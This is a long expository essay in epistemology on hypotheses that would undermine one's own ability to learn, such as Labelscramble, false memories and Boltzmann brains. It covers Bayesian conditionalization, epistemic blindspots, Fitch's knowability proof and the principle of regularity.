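# Certainty About Hypotheses That Would Impair One's Own Ability to Learn

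## The question and the concepts it needs

Some hypotheses would, if true, make the evidence for them unreliable. Philosophers call them self-undermining. *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (Elga 2025) gives an example. A woman swallows a pill from a bottle that she is fairly sure holds aspirin, then looks at the label. She seems to read that the drug is "Labelscramble", which makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the real text on pill bottles. She has taken no other pill. Should she believe that she has taken Labelscramble?

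Either answer seems to undermine itself. Suppose she believes that she has not taken Labelscramble. Then she has no reason to distrust her eyesight, and since she seems to see a Labelscramble label on the bottle she drew from, she should conclude that she has taken it. Now suppose she believes that she has taken it. Then the words in front of her are probably random text, which could as easily have described a cough syrup, and they were her only reason for the belief. In this alleged predicament, called cognitive instability, accepting the hypothesis appears to remove the reason for accepting it.

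The stakes in the pill bottle case are small, but the same structure appears in physics, where some theories imply that most apparent memories are random, including any memory of the observations that support the theory. The general question is whether an agent can be justified in being certain, and not just highly confident, of a hypothesis whose truth would impair its ability to learn. Justification requires a good reason, which the woman may lack even if she is sure she swallowed the drug and is right. The impairment can be narrow or broad. Labelscramble affects only the reading of pill bottles, so she can still telephone the pharmacist, whose answer does not depend on the faculty in doubt. If a hypothesis implies that every faculty fails together, no such check is available.

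### Four ways to impair a learner

Labelscramble is a case of false input. The woman's memory and reasoning work properly, but the information she receives through one channel may be noise.

*Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (Elga 2024) illustrates false memory with an example adapted from Frank Arntzenius. Two routes, A and B, lead to the city of Shangri-La. Just inside the city, everyone who came by A loses the memory of that journey and acquires a false memory of having come by B. An acolyte who knows this tosses a fair coin to choose her route, travels by B, and is certain of her route until she enters the city. Once inside, she still remembers coming by B. Her memory is accurate, but it is in doubt because she would have the same memory if she had come by A.

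Faulty reasoning is harder to catch because we have to check it with the same faculty that produced it. Suppose a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airfield, then learns that the thin air at her altitude may have impaired her judgement. Her fuel gauge and map are as reliable as before, but she has reason to doubt the inference she drew from them. If she repeats the calculation, she has to rely on the same judgement that may be impaired.

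The last impairment is the learner's death. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, the physicist Carroll (2017) discusses the possibility that empty space in its present state is unstable and could decay to a state of lower energy, which would eliminate life as we know it. He puts the chance of such a decay reaching the Earth within a century at about one in a hundred million, even if one begins in each region the size of the observable universe during every period as long as the universe's present age. The relevant evidence, which includes measurements of the Higgs boson, is ordinary, and the hypothesis gives no reason to distrust it. But nobody would survive to learn that the prediction had come true.

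The hypothesis that one is a Boltzmann brain combines all four. A Boltzmann brain is a conscious being that forms through a random fluctuation of matter and typically lasts only a moment. Someone who is one has false input and false memories, no particular reason to trust her reasoning, and almost no time to find out that she is one.

### Credence, certainty and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Certainty is credence 1, and credence 0 in a hypothesis amounts to certainty that it is false. The usual rule for changing credences is conditionalization: an agent who learns some evidence E, and nothing else, should adopt as her new credence in a hypothesis H her old credence in H given E, written P(H | E). For puzzles about evidence it is often handier to work with odds, meaning the credence in H divided by the credence in its negation. The odds form of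 Bayes' theorem is then

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

Suppose a shop buys one lamp in ten from a careless supplier, 60 per cent of whose lamps flicker, and the rest from a careful one, 20 per cent of whose lamps flicker. A customer's lamp flickers. Before she saw it flicker, the odds that it came from the careless supplier were 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3, so the new odds are 3 to 9, and her credence that it came from the careless supplier rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The flickering is evidence for the careless supplier, but the lamp is still more likely to have come from the careful one.

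The flicker would make her certain only if the careful supplier's lamps had zero probability of flickering, because only then would it eliminate every alternative and raise her credence to 1. In general, conditionalization makes an uncertain agent certain of H only when she already gave zero credence to getting that evidence with H false. A question about certainty is therefore partly a question about what the agent was entitled to rule out beforehand, and most real agents are probably entitled to rule out little.

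Certainty also differs from high confidence in that conditionalization cannot lower it. Suppose someone has credence 0.999 that her memory is random, which is odds of 999 to 1. Evidence 10,000 times more probable if her memory is sound would lower that credence to about 0.09. If she starts from credence 1, no evidence can lower it by conditionalization, because her odds on the alternative are 0 and stay 0 whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them. This is awkward for a hypothesis about one's own ability to learn, because an agent wrongly certain that her faculties have failed, or that they work, could never correct the error by this rule.

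The Shangri-La case challenges the rule of simple conditionalization. Before she reaches the gate, the acolyte has credence 1 that she took route B. Many philosophers think her credence should be one half after she passes through the gate, but, as Elga points out following Arntzenius, the rule cannot produce that change.

The theorem leaves open two questions that matter here. One is where the old credences (the "priors") come from. An agent could be certain from the start that every label she reads is a hallucination, and her credences could still obey every law of probability. Dogramaci (2026), in *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, rejects the view that every coherent starting point is rational, because it would make the flat-earther as rational as anyone else. He adds that empirical evidence alone cannot settle which prior is right, since the weight of the evidence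 depends on the prior. If he is right, any defence of certainty has to rest partly on argument that does not depend on observation.

The theorem also doesn't specify what counts as evidence. "The label reads Labelscramble" and "the label seems to me to read Labelscramble" are different propositions, and someone who conditionalizes on the first, stronger one has already assumed that her eyes work. Dogramaci deliberately treats strong propositions of this sort as evidence (he has hands, there is a cat over there), and on that basis is sure that he is not a Boltzmann brain. Readers who think that evidence consists only of how things seem will think he reaches this conclusion too quickly. Epistemologists have long disagreed about what counts as evidence, and much of the argument about self-undermining hypotheses depends on it.

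### Defeaters

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. In Elga's example, someone who sees a clock showing 8:17 has good reason to think that the time is 8:17, until she learns that the clock is broken and displays a random time. It may still be 8:17, but the clock was her only evidence, so it would be unreasonable for her to stay confident. Evidence that the time is 9:40 would also defeat her belief, but by supporting a different time rather than by showing that the clock is unreliable.

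A person usually learns of a defeater through a source other than the one it discredits. In an example of Dogramaci's that Elga discusses, a man sees an apple on a table and then hears that he is probably in a trial of a drug that induces hallucinations of apples on tables. His reason for believing what he heard about the drug does not depend on whether there is an apple. The woman with the pill bottle is in a worse position because she got the information that discredits her reading of the label by reading that label.

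Defeaters that concern the agent's own reasoning or judgement, like the pilot's news about the thin air, are called higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* lists respect for such evidence as one of four approaches to doubting one's own judgement. The other three are based on the consistency of the agent's beliefs, on rules linking what she should believe to what she thinks of her own competence, and on the idea that she should treat herself as a measuring instrument and match her confidence to her expected reliability.

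### Self-locating belief

A passenger who wakes on a night train may know the whole timetable, including that the train reaches Vienna at six, without knowing whether it is six now. She lacks a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when she is, rather than about what the world as a whole is like. The hypothesis that one is a Boltzmann brain is also self-locating. A thinker could know that the universe contains both ordinary people and Boltzmann brains with exactly her impressions, and still wonder which of them she is. But *Realism about the external world* (2026) sets out a view on which a person is a "self state" that the ordinary observers and the Boltzmann brains all equally represent, so it is a category mistake to ask which of those pieces of matter she is.

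Those who do think it a proper question disagree about which of two rules to use. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were a random member of the actual observers in a chosen class. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), one favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in one's situation they imply. The two rules give different answers in the following case. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, in room 1, and on tails it creates two, in rooms 1 and 2. A woman wakes in one of the rooms, knows the arrangement, and cannot see the number on her door. What should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

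Under SSA, with the people the machine creates as the reference class, her credence in heads should be 1/2. Someone was certain to wake in a room however the coin landed, so her waking is not evidence for either outcome. Under SIA it should be 1/3, because tails implies twice as many people in her position. If she then finds the number 1 on her door, her credence in heads rises to 2/3 under SSA and 1/2 under SIA, because heads guaranteed her room 1 and tails gave her only an even chance of it.

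Both rules can lead to conclusions that seem overconfident. If tails creates a million people, SIA gives odds of a million to one on tails before anyone has looked at the coin. Carroll reports Nick Bostrom's objection, known as the Presumptuous Philosopher, that someone who reasons this way can all but rule out a cosmology with fewer observers without taking any data. For SSA, Carroll gives an example from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki in which biochemistry makes it an even chance that Jupiter holds a trillion intelligent creatures. A human who reasons as a random member of all the intelligent beings in the solar system would lower that chance to below one per cent just from being human. If the reference class includes only humans, the chance stays at one half, and SSA doesn't specify which class to use. Elga, whose own treatment of Boltzmann brains relies on a rule in the spirit of SSA,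 grants that the correct one is not known.

### A short history of the problem

The recent discussion begins with David Albert's *Time and Chance* (2000), a book on the foundations of statistical mechanics, the theory that explains the behaviour of heat by the motions of large numbers of particles. In almost every proposed theory, the basic laws of motion permit any sequence of events to run in reverse. Ludwig Boltzmann had argued that entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, is almost sure to be higher in the future. If the laws are symmetrical in time, the same argument implies that entropy was almost surely higher in the past. Fossils would then not come from dinosaurs, and records of experiments would be equally unreliable, including those that support the physics itself. Trusting these records would be reasonable if the universe began in a state of low entropy, an assumption Albert called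 the "Past Hypothesis".

In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) ask how an individual thinker should revise her beliefs on learning that one of her faculties is unreliable, and whether the answer changes if the faculty is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong.

Before 2017, philosophers of physics had pointed out that cosmologies full of Boltzmann brains undermine the records that support them. That year, Carroll asked whether a theory on which most observers are Boltzmann brains can be both true and justifiably believed. He credits Albert with the phrase "cognitively unstable", though Elga traces the term to Carroll. In *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, Wallace (2022) asked whether the apparent evidence for such theories supports them, given that physicists know of it largely through records and testimony. In a 2025 reply, Elga raised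 the prior question of whether the instability is real. Dogramaci's draft of August 2026 returns to Albert's starting point and asks whether anyone has a principled reason to believe the Past Hypothesis.

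## Sorting hypotheses by whether they could be known if true

Before weighing the evidence for a hypothesis about her own faculties, an agent can ask whether she could know it now if it were true. The answer doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, but she can use it to work out what kind of reason for believing the hypothesis she could hope to find, and in some cases to conclude that she should stop looking.

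Some hypotheses can be true although the agent cannot know them at the time. Examples are "I have no beliefs", "there is a spider in my shoe, and I do not know that there is" and, if the dead know nothing, "I am dead". The agent can know other hypotheses, but never by undergoing the event they describe. She may know that a certain dose of a poison would kill her, because she has read what it did to other people, but she cannot find this out by swallowing it. There are also hypotheses she can know even while the impairment lasts. The woman who took Labelscramble can telephone the pharmacist while the drug is still working, and a man can learn from an optician's test that he is colour-blind.

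A rough test for whether a hypothesis is unknowable is to specify the person and time it is about, suppose that the person knows it at that time, and see whether a contradiction follows. For example, if Anna knows at noon that she has no beliefs at noon, then she must also believe it, which contradicts her having no beliefs. No contradiction follows from supposing that she knows at noon that she has taken Labelscramble. She may have no evidence of it, but a telephone call could provide some.

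### Moore's paradox and blindspots

The best-known sentences that fail this test come from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who in 1942 discussed "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". Moore's paradox is that this could easily be true, since people forget films, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the common explanation that the speaker contradicts himself without uttering a contradiction. By asserting that he went, he presents himself as believing it, and then denies that he does.

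The oddity disappears if someone else says the same thing about Moore, or if he says it about his past beliefs. It also disappears inside a conditional, so I can sensibly think, "If I went to the pictures last Tuesday and do not believe it, my memory is failing." The future-tense version sounds odder, because we usually expect our future selves to be better informed than we are. Bas van Fraassen based his principle of reflection on this idea, holding that I ought to believe now whatever I foresee that I will believe later. The principle needs an exception for anyone who expects her faculties to get worse. People limit the cash they take to a bar because they do not trust the judgement they will have at midnight, and someone who expects amnesia can sensibly say that she went to the pictures but will not believe it next year.

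Some sentences that sound self-defeating can still be known to be true. *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox* (Sorensen, 1982) recounts a 1948 discussion in which D. J. O'Connor grouped "I am not speaking now" with "I remember nothing at all". A silent man can know that he is not speaking, and the sentence becomes false only if he says it aloud. But to think "I remember nothing at all" he would have to remember what the words mean, so he could not know it even in silence.

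Sorensen calls a truth that is out of someone's reach in this way an epistemic blindspot. Dodd (2015) states the definition in *Hope, knowledge, and blindspots*: a proposition is a blindspot for an individual at a time if and only if it is consistent but that individual cannot know it at that time. Blindspots are counterexamples to the natural assumptions that I can know whatever you can know, and that if I can know something at one time, I can know it at any other.

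An accusation of a specific error is a blindspot for the person accused. Suppose Anna believes that she locked her door, and a friend has excellent evidence that she did not. If she accepts the evidence, she stops believing that she locked the door, so she is no longer mistaken. She can learn that she was wrong, but she can never know "I believe that I locked the door, and I did not" while it is true. She can, however, know that she is wrong about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a string of blindspots joined by "or" is not normally a blindspot. In its example, someone with no idea how many stars there are can reasonably think that either the number is even and she does not believe it is even, or the number is odd and she does not believe it is odd. Similarly, "some of my memories are false" is an ordinary hypothesis that most people have good reason to accept,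 even though they cannot know that a particular memory is false while they still trust it.

The hypothesis at the other extreme is that all one's faculties have failed. If knowledge requires a trustworthy source, a person in this condition knows nothing, including that her faculties have failed. Socrates supposedly knew that he knew nothing, which is a contradiction, because he would then have known something. The encyclopedia suggests that he could have avoided the contradiction by claiming only to believe that he knew nothing.

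People can sometimes be confident of a hypothesis that they could not know. Someone who holds one lottery ticket in a million can give credence 0.999999 to "my ticket will lose, and I do not know that it will", since most people are reluctant to say that long odds alone amount to knowledge. She can also be almost certain of "my ticket will lose, and I am not certain that it will", and be right. But if she becomes certain of it, she is wrong. Credence in a conjunction cannot exceed credence in either part, so she would also be certain that the ticket will lose, which makes the second half false. Believing "I have no beliefs" makes it false even without certainty.

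### Fitch's proof

Moore's sentence can't be known by one particular person at one particular time, but a proof that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963 concerns truths that no one can ever know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the proof came from an anonymous 1945 referee's report, whose author was later identified as the logician Alonzo Church. It challenges the principle that every truth can be known, which several philosophies that tie truth to verification seem committed to. Let Kp mean "someone at some time knows that p".

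1. Suppose, in order to refute it, that K(p and not-Kp). Someone at some time knows both that p and that nobody ever knows that p.
2. Then Kp and K(not-Kp), because anyone who knows a conjunction knows each part of it.
3. Then Kp and not-Kp, because nobody can know a falsehood.
4. Line 3 is a contradiction, so the supposition is false: not-K(p and not-Kp).
5. The argument so far uses no facts about the world, so line 4 holds necessarily. It is impossible that K(p and not-Kp).
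6. Now assume that every truth can be known. If "p and not-Kp" is true, then it is possible that K(p and not-Kp).
7. Line 5 excludes that possibility, so "p and not-Kp" is not true, whatever p is.
8. Therefore, for every p, if p is true then Kp.

So if every truth can be known, then for every truth, someone at some time knows it. That is absurd, because nobody ever knew exactly how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died.

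Only lines 1 to 5 matter for sorting hypotheses, and they adapt easily to a single agent. *Frederic Fitch and epistemic blindspotting*, a thesis on the proof, notes that Fitch left out agents and times, and supplies a version that includes them. If K means "Anna knows at noon", the same steps show that Anna cannot know at noon that "p is true and Anna does not know p at noon". They do not show that Ben cannot know this, because line 3 would then be "Ben knows p and Anna does not", which is not a contradiction.

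### Replies to the proof

Timothy Williamson accepts that some truths are unknowable. He considers this an embarrassment for certain philosophical theories, whose defenders overlooked a simple counterexample, but not a paradox. He has also shown how those defenders could resist the last step by adopting intuitionistic logic, in which disproving the denial of a statement does not prove the statement. Line 7 then yields only that if p is true, it is not the case that nobody ever knows it, which is weaker than Kp. But it still follows that if nobody ever knows that p, then p is false. That might be tolerable in mathematics, but it is hard to believe about everyday claims, such as that there is a spider in a shoe.

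Others look for the mistake elsewhere. J. C. Beall questions whether the contradiction in line 3 is impossible. He points to the sentence "this sentence is unknown", which seems to be provably both known and unknown, and proposes a logic in which a contradiction can be true without everything else following from it. Dorothy Edgington argues that the principle should require only that someone in a possible situation could know what is true in the actual one. In a slightly different history somebody looks in the shoe, and perhaps she could know that in our history the spider was there and nobody knew. Williamson objects that she could not single out our history as the one she is thinking about. Jonathan Kvanvig objects that "someone" in Fitch's sentence concerns actual people, but concerns merely possible people once the sentence follows "it is possible that". Williamson replies that Kvanvig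 has shown only that the sentence would concern different people if uttered in a different world, not that its meaning shifts when we utter it here.

Other replies restrict the principle. Neil Tennant applies it only to statements that someone can be supposed to know without contradiction, which excludes Fitch's sentence by the same test that identified the unknowable hypotheses above. Michael Dummett applies it only to basic statements, which excludes Fitch's sentence along with many harmless compound statements. Critics complain that only the threat of paradox motivates such restrictions. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno have also derived Fitch's result without violating Tennant's restriction, given some further assumptions about knowledge.

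*Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (Fan 2026) tries to supply the missing motivation. Fan distinguishes propositions that people can understand from "graspable" ones, which an agent can hold stably as candidates for knowledge. We can understand "p, and nobody knows that p", and can suppose it or even believe it. But supposing that someone knows it leads to a contradiction, so it is not graspable. Fan then argues that "every truth can be known" was only ever meant to cover graspable truths, and that joining two graspable propositions with "and" may form an ungraspable one. Line 6 is then illegitimate, because it applies the principle to a conjunction the principle may not cover. Fan shows that this blocks the conclusion with a three-state model in which every truth in the permitted range can be known but one of them is not known. The same restriction blocks Lloyd Humberstone's puzzle,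 in which a finite group whose members know every truth between them must include someone who knows every truth alone.

Fan's proposal explains why an anti-realist might never have intended to include Fitch's sentence. It may still be ad hoc, since the argument that the sentence is ungraspable essentially repeats lines 1 to 3. Another drawback is that the weakened principle no longer guarantees that anyone can know "it is raining and it is cold", although nothing in that conjunction is self-defeating.

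The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether or where the proof goes wrong. The answer matters little to someone sorting hypotheses about herself. Apart from Beall's, these replies save the general principle by changing its logic or its scope, or by bringing in a knower from another possible situation, and none of them gives Anna a way to know at noon both that there is a spider in her shoe and that she does not know it.

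### Existing now and existing tomorrow

If the dead do not think, "I am dead" is false whenever anyone thinks it. There are also sentences that are true whenever anyone thinks them, such as "I exist". Descartes made this the starting point of his *Meditations* (1641), arguing that even a demon trying to deceive him about everything could not do so unless he existed. Yet he might never have existed, since his parents might never have met. This can seem puzzling, because a sentence that nobody can think falsely seems to state something that had to be true.

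In *Demonstratives* (1989), a work on words such as "I", "here" and "now", the philosopher David Kaplan explained how both can be true. "I" refers to whoever is using it, and only someone who exists can use it, so "I exist" is true in every context in which someone thinks it. But when Descartes thinks "I exist", he is thinking that Descartes exists, which is false in any possible history in which he was never born. A sentence can therefore be true in every context of use without being true in every possible history.

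An agent can safely be certain of this contingent hypothesis because she cannot have credence 1 in it at a moment when it is false. The usual objection to credence 1, that conditionalization could never correct it, therefore does not apply.

The guarantee covers only the moment of thinking. A man who thinks "I will exist tomorrow" and dies in his sleep is wrong, even though he existed when he thought it. "I existed yesterday" can also be false, since a being that had formed a second ago with false memories could think it and be wrong. Tonight a person can be certain that if she is thinking tomorrow, she will exist tomorrow. If she is there tomorrow, she can then be certain that she exists. But tonight she cannot infer from either of these whether she will wake.

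It follows that "I shall be dead tomorrow" is not a blindspot. A prisoner awaiting execution may know it, and so may someone who has swallowed a poison and read the literature on it. But the person who took the poison cannot learn by her own trial that the dose is lethal, because if it is, she will not be alive to draw the conclusion. How much she could learn from surviving is a further question. Her evidence that the dose is lethal has to come from chemistry or from what happened to others, and it can be very strong. An anaesthetic is different, because the patient can wake up, look at the clock and see that she has lost two hours. The decay of empty space that Carroll discusses is the extreme case, since it would leave no bystanders to learn from it either.

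### Changing the time or the person

A blindspot belongs to a person at a time, so changing either can remove it. Suppose a patient's operation is at noon. At eleven she can know "I shall be unconscious at noon" from the surgeon's timetable. At noon she cannot know "I am unconscious now", although the anaesthetist beside her can know that she is. By two o'clock she can know "I was unconscious at noon". She may in a sense know throughout that she is unconscious at noon, as she still knows French while she sleeps, but at noon she cannot have the self-locating belief that it is now noon.

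The lethal dose example goes in the other direction, from knowable to unknowable. Before a woman takes the dose, she can know that it would kill her. Afterwards, if the dead know nothing, "it has killed me" is a blindspot for her because she cannot know it if it is true. Her doctor can know that the dose is lethal to her both before and after she takes it and, unlike her, can learn this by watching its effect.

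A blindspot can arise simply because time passes, without any damage to the agent. Suppose a teacher announces that she will give one test next week, on Monday, Wednesday or Friday, and that the students will not know the day beforehand. In Sorensen's view, the students can know on Sunday that this is true. If there has been no test by Thursday, the announcement implies that the test is on Friday and that the students do not know it, which is a blindspot for them. They then no longer know that the announcement is true, although they have forgotten nothing and the teacher has given no sign of being unreliable. Her colleagues, whom she does not mean to surprise, can still know it. Sorensen's solution to this puzzle is one of many, but if it is right, even ideal reasoners with the same facts may have to disagree, because a blindspot for one may not be a blindspot for another.

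The table gives examples of each class, with the times at which the agent and other people could know them.

| Class | Hypothesis | When the agent can know it | When someone else can know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowable by the agent while true | "I am dead" | Never, though she can know beforehand that she will die | After her death |
| | "I have no beliefs" | Before losing them or after recovering them | At the time |
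| | "I am unconscious" | Beforehand, or after waking | At the time |
| | "There is a spider in my shoe, and I do not know it" | Later, in the past tense | At the time |
| | "None of my faculties is trustworthy" | Before the failure or after a recovery | At the time, with sound faculties |
| Knowable, but not by undergoing it | "This dose would kill me" | Before it kills her, from chemistry or the fate of others | Beforehand, or by watching |
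| | "A decay of empty space will end all life" | Beforehand, from physics | Beforehand only |
| Knowable during the impairment | "I have taken Labelscramble" | At any time, from the pharmacist | At any time |
| | "I am colour-blind" | At any time, from a test | At any time |
| | "Some of my memories are false" | At any time, for example from an old diary | At any time |

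## Updating on evidence from a faculty that may be broken

Until the woman with the pill bottle telephones the pharmacist, all her evidence about Labelscramble comes through the faculty the drug would impair. According to the instability argument, if she doubts that she took the drug, she is committed to trusting the label, and if she believes that she took it, she loses her only reason for believing so. Elga thinks both halves are mistaken. He finds that what she would believe if she simply conditionalized depends on details the story leaves open.

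Let L be the hypothesis that she has taken Labelscramble, and let E be the evidence that she seems to see a label reading "Labelscramble". Suppose that before looking, she gave L a credence of one in a thousand, and that the drug picks its hallucinated text at random from 10,000 drug descriptions.

### Three versions of the case

In Elga's Version 1, the woman starts out certain that Labelscramble is the only hallucinogen around, that she has swallowed nothing but a pill from this bottle, that the bottle's label is accurate, and that her eyesight is perfect unless she takes a hallucinogen. If she has not taken Labelscramble, then the bottle does not contain it, the accurate label names something else, and her perfect eyes read that label correctly. So she cannot seem to see "Labelscramble" without having taken it. In symbols, P(E and not-L) = 0, and therefore

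P(L | E) = P(E and L) / [P(E and L) + P(E and not-L)] = 1.

Before she looked, the chance that she had taken the drug and would then hallucinate this particular text was only one in ten million. But she has ruled out every other way of getting the impression, so she should be certain that she took the drug. Contrary to the second half of the instability argument, she also has a reason to think so, because the impression was much more likely to arise if she had taken the drug than if she had not.

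In this version, the real label does read "Labelscramble", because the label is accurate and the bottle contains Labelscramble. Her hallucination happens to match the truth. Elga thinks the case seems paradoxical because we do not expect a faculty's output to be evidence both that the faculty is malfunctioning and that it is right this time.

Hardly anyone is in a position to be so sure of the background. Pharmacies mislabel bottles, other drugs cause hallucinations, and eyes fail without any drug. Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, says it is more realistic to give a little credence to many such possibilities, which Elga calls "fishy" hypotheses. In Version 2 there are k of them, including L. They are mutually exclusive, have about the same prior, and make E about equally likely. After she reads the label, her credence in each should be about 1/k.

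For example, suppose that there are 100 fishy hypotheses, each with a prior of 0.0001, and that each gives her one chance in 10,000 of seeming to see this label. Suppose also that the chance is one in a billion if nothing fishy is going on. Reading the label then raises her credence that something is fishy from 0.01 to about 0.999, but her credence in L rises only from 0.0001 to about 0.01. Similarly, when a shop till is fifty pounds short, it can be almost certain that one of a hundred employees took the money, even though no particular employee is likely to have taken it.

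This answers the first half of the instability argument. The woman can doubt that she has taken Labelscramble without trusting the label, because she is nearly certain that something is wrong with the label, her eyes or the pill. If the fishy hypotheses start with unequal priors, the more ordinary ones will tend to end up most probable. In his 2024 draft, Elga expects that in many such cases the woman would give most of her credence to a mislabelled bottle and very little to a psychotic episode, so she would lose some trust in her surroundings but wouldn't have to rethink her central beliefs.

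In Version 3, people who take the drug see a string of 100 random characters, whereas a randomly labelled bottle always carries the label of a real drug. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are about 10^143 possible strings, nearly all of them gibberish. Assuming there are 10,000 real drugs, she is roughly 10^139 times more likely to see a legible label about Labelscramble if the bottle was labelled at random than if she took the drug. The label is still strong evidence that something is wrong, but it is now almost decisive evidence against her having taken Labelscramble.

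### Why she does not have to trust the label

The woman can get the word "Labelscramble" from the label without trusting it, because she reasons only from the fact that the word appears there. Elga suggests that people do the same with someone they have come to regard as a liar. They stop adopting his claims and reason instead from the fact that he made them. If a liar says that the bank is closed, I learn little about the bank, but I may learn that he wants to keep me away from it.

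In an interview with Carroll, Elga described another example, which he credits to the philosopher Roger White. A woman points an X-ray machine at its own insides, and the picture shows a fried egg. She should stop trusting the machine, because good X-ray machines do not produce pictures like that, but she would not conclude that it runs on a fried egg. She can say that she does not know what is inside it, and that answer is stable.

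The broken clock's reading of 8:17, however, is not evidence about the time, because the clock is equally likely to show 8:17 at any time, so the likelihood ratio between any two times is 1. If a clock shows 45:70, we learn that it is broken, but not what time it is. The woman's impression of the label is useful in the same way, because some hypotheses about her eyes and the pill make that impression much more likely than others do.

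The inference also works without Version 1's certainty about her eyesight. Elga's 2024 draft assumes that the label is accurate, that her impression of it is either random or perfectly accurate, and that a random impression is equally likely to read "Labelscramble" whether or not she has taken the drug. Let R be the hypothesis that her impression is random, and let r be the chance that a random impression reads "Labelscramble". If she has not taken the drug, only a random impression can produce E, so P(E | not-L) = P(R | not-L) × r. If she has taken it, P(E | L) is at least P(R | L) × r. The r cancels when we divide, leaving

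P(E | L) / P(E | not-L) ≥ P(R | L) / P(R | not-L).

Suppose the drug always works, and one person in a thousand who has not taken it sees random text anyway. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, and her credence in L rises from 0.001 to about one half. She never assumes that she can read the label. If the drug sometimes fails, the ratio is higher, because anyone on whom it failed would read the true label, which names the drug.

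### Testing the certainty by adding rivals

In Version 1 the woman ends with credence 1 in L. Suppose she had also considered that someone might have stuck a Labelscramble label on a bottle of aspirin. If this rival hypothesis has the same prior as L and the same chance of producing E, her credence in L after reading the label is 1/2. With 99 such rivals it is 1/100. Her credence changes only because of which explanations she was prepared to consider beforehand, since the label, the drug and her experience are the same in every case.

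Her certainty therefore came from her prior certainties, and the drug doesn't even have to be a good explanation of what she saw. Suppose she keeps all the assumptions of Version 1, except that the drug works as in Version 3 and almost always produces gibberish. The chance of hallucinating a legible label is then about one in 10^143, but she should still become certain of L because she gave every alternative a credence of exactly zero.

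The same assumptions can also leave her with no answer. Egan and Elga stress that an anti-reliable faculty calls for a very different response from a merely unreliable one. Suppose that Labelscramble makes people see any drug's label except the right one. If she has taken it, the real label reads "Labelscramble", so that word cannot appear to her. If she has not taken it, Version 1's assumptions imply that the word cannot appear to her either. If it appears anyway, she has observed something to which she gave probability zero, and conditionalizing on it would require dividing by zero.

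She may have been justified in ruling the rivals out, though Elga describes the assumptions of Version 1 as extreme. He correctly points out that her evidence for them need not depend on her being able to read labels reliably. Even if it does, the timing helps her. If she learned that labels are usually accurate by reading many of them before she swallowed the pill, the hypothesis that she has just taken Labelscramble casts no doubt on what she read then. If the hypothesis were instead that she has hallucinated labels all her life, her earlier reading would also be in doubt, and she would need another source of evidence.

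Even good evidence of this kind falls short of certainty. Suppose she has checked 10,000 bottles and never found a wrong label. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives a chance of about one in 10,000 that the next label is wrong. If a wrong label is equally likely to name any of 10,000 drugs, the chance of a wrong label that reads "Labelscramble" is about one in a hundred million. That is a tenth of the chance that she took the drug and then hallucinated those words, so her credence in L should be about 0.91. To reach 0.99, she would have to think there was no more than about a one in a billion chance of seeing this label without having taken the drug, whether because of a pharmacy mistake, a practical joke or failing eyesight.

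### Regularity

Some philosophers think she should never have had those zeros. Regularity is the principle that an agent should give credence 0 only to what is impossible, and hence credence 1 only to what is necessary. A wrong label is possible, so a regular agent gives it some credence and cannot become certain of L by reading the label.

In 1980 David Lewis defended regularity as a condition on reasonable initial credences. He argued that someone who started out by violating it and then learned by conditionalizing would refuse to believe some things, however strong the evidence for them. Abner Shimony had given a betting argument for regularity in 1955. If I am certain that the label is accurate, I should regard it as fair to pay a pound for a ticket that pays back a pound if the label is accurate. I could lose my pound on this bet but could not gain anything.

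Regularity conflicts with conditionalization if it applies at every stage of an agent's life, because an agent who learns E becomes certain of E, although E might have been false. Lewis therefore applied regularity to initial credences. Even there, "I exist" looks like an exception, since it is contingent but any thinker can safely be certain of it.

The best-known objection to regularity concerns infinite sets of possibilities. If a spinning pointer stops at random on a circle, it could stop at any of infinitely many points, all equally likely. No positive number, however small, can be the probability of each, because enough of them would add up to more than 1. Some defenders of regularity answer that the probability is infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson replied in 2007 with the example of a fair coin tossed once a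 second forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. For this to happen, the first toss must land heads, which has probability 1/2, and so must every later toss. But the later tosses form a sequence exactly like the whole one, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. Then x = x/2, so x must be 0. Defenders of infinitesimals can deny that the two sequences are equally likely to be all heads, since the whole sequence contains all the later tosses plus the first.

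Even if Williamson is right about the coin, his argument doesn't help the woman with the pill bottle, because she is not choosing among infinitely many equally likely points. Wrong labels are a common kind of mistake, and she could easily have given this one a small positive credence. Williamson's view of evidence helps her more. He holds that a person's evidence consists of what she knows, and that what she knows has probability 1 on her evidence. If she knows that the label is accurate, she is entitled to rule out a wrong label. But she may be unable to tell whether she knows it. Seeming to read a notice about a drug that scrambles labels could also make her stop knowing it, so on this view a proposition with probability 1 can still come into doubt later.

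### Trust that nobody has earned

Regularity requires her not to be certain that her faculties work, but it doesn't determine how confident she should be. If she needs evidence that a faculty is reliable before she may rely on it, she needs another faculty to gather that evidence, and will eventually run out of faculties. Crispin Wright proposed in 2004 that some trust, which he calls entitlement, requires no evidence. Roughly, a person is entitled to take something for granted in an inquiry if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rely on further assumptions that are no more secure. For example, someone adding up a bill may take it for granted that she can add.

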